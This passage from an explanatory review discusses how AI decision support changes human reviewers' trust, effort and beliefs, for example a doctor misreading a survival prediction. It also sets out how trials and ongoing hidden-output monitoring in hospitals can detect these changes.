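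Steyvers and Mayer haven't yet tested the model on people, and some of its assumptions are strong. It assumes that people know whether they would have been right without the advice. It also assumes that the AI is never wrong, so any loss of trust is harmful, whereas following a real model's advice less often may be sensible. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied overruled the software less over time. Steyvers and Mayer's model predicts the opposite when advice is redundant, although the radiologists may have had other reasons.

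If reviewers' attention declines as they see more advice, the no-interference assumption fails, and a trial that shows advice on half of the cases will overstate the benefit of showing it on every case. Researchers could detect this by giving some reviewers advice on a quarter of their cases, others on half and others on all, and comparing how the groups respond to the same advice.

### When a prediction changes beliefs about everyone

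A prediction about one patient can also change what a doctor believes about other patients. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict an outcome, such as months of survival, without using the treatment as an input. The outcome depends on which treatment the doctor chooses, just as it depended on the decision in the bail example.

The doctor in their model doesn't see the training data. The doctor first treats the prediction as a clue about the data and uses Bayes' theorem to update beliefs about the population, including how well the treatment works. The doctor then uses the updated beliefs to estimate the treatment's effect on this patient, and gives the treatment if the expected benefit is large enough.

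The following invented example leaves out most of the uncertainty. Patients survive 4 months plus e months for each unit of a drug, and the doctor doesn't know e. The model was trained on patients who got 10 units, and it predicts 14 months, so e is 1. But the doctor wrongly believes that those patients got 20 units, and concludes that e is 0.5. The doctor therefore expects 20 units to add 5 months compared with 10 units, when it would actually add 10. If the side effects of the higher dose are worth enduring only for a gain of at least 7 months, the doctor chooses the lower dose. Before seeing the prediction, the doctor had estimated e at 0.9 and would have correctly chosen the higher dose.

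In simulations, Nyberg and colleagues found that one mistaken prior belief can make decision support harmful, even if the doctor reasons perfectly and the model has the correct form. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof about ideal reviewers, because this doctor is wrong about how the output relates to the outcome. The remedy is for the doctor to learn how the patients in the training data were treated, which is different from calibrating trust.

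Nyberg and colleagues study a single decision. But if the doctor keeps the revised belief about the drug, it will also affect the decision about the next patient, even when the display is off. In a trial that hides the output on random cases, the unaided decisions would then come from someone whose beliefs the model had already changed. Researchers could detect this by comparing those decisions with the decisions of doctors who had never used the model, or by asking doctors what they believe about the treatment before and after the trial.

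### Which approaches fail, and what would show it

The four approaches are vulnerable to different changes, because each relies on measuring something once and using it later.

| Change | What fails | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort on the first answer | Combination rules and counts of right and wrong patterns that use it as h0 | Announcing at random whether output will follow |
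| Loss or gain of unaided skill | Deferral and combination rules based on old unaided decisions | Months with or without the model for randomly chosen reviewers, then an unaided test for all |
| Learning about the model | Fitted models of h1 without memory, and short trials of potential decisions | Random start dates, with new and experienced users compared on the same cases |
| Model update | Fitted models of h1, and trial results for the old model | Random update dates |
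| Different share of positive cases | Fitted cutoffs, and any risk calculated from the old mix of cases | The same cases in sets with different shares of positives |
| Carry-over of attention or beliefs | Trials that randomise cases within a reviewer | Different shares of advised cases for different reviewers |

The evidence-weighing approach is missing from most rows because its benchmark describes an ideal reviewer, whose possible performance on the same evidence doesn't change when a real reviewer loses skill or attention. Researchers still have to recalculate the benchmark when the model or the mix of cases changes. The approach's estimates of a real reviewer's trust or awareness go out of date as easily as any other fitted numbers.

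A hospital that already uses a model can watch for several of these changes by hiding the output on a small random share of cases indefinitely. If it handles 10,000 cases a year and hides the output on 5% of them, it would have 500 unaided decisions a year. If the output lowers the error rate by 2.4 percentage points, as in the invented example, hiding it would lead to about 12 extra errors a year. The hospital could reliably detect a rise of about 6 percentage points in the unaided error rate from one year to the next. Detecting a slower rise would require several years of data or hiding the output on more cases.
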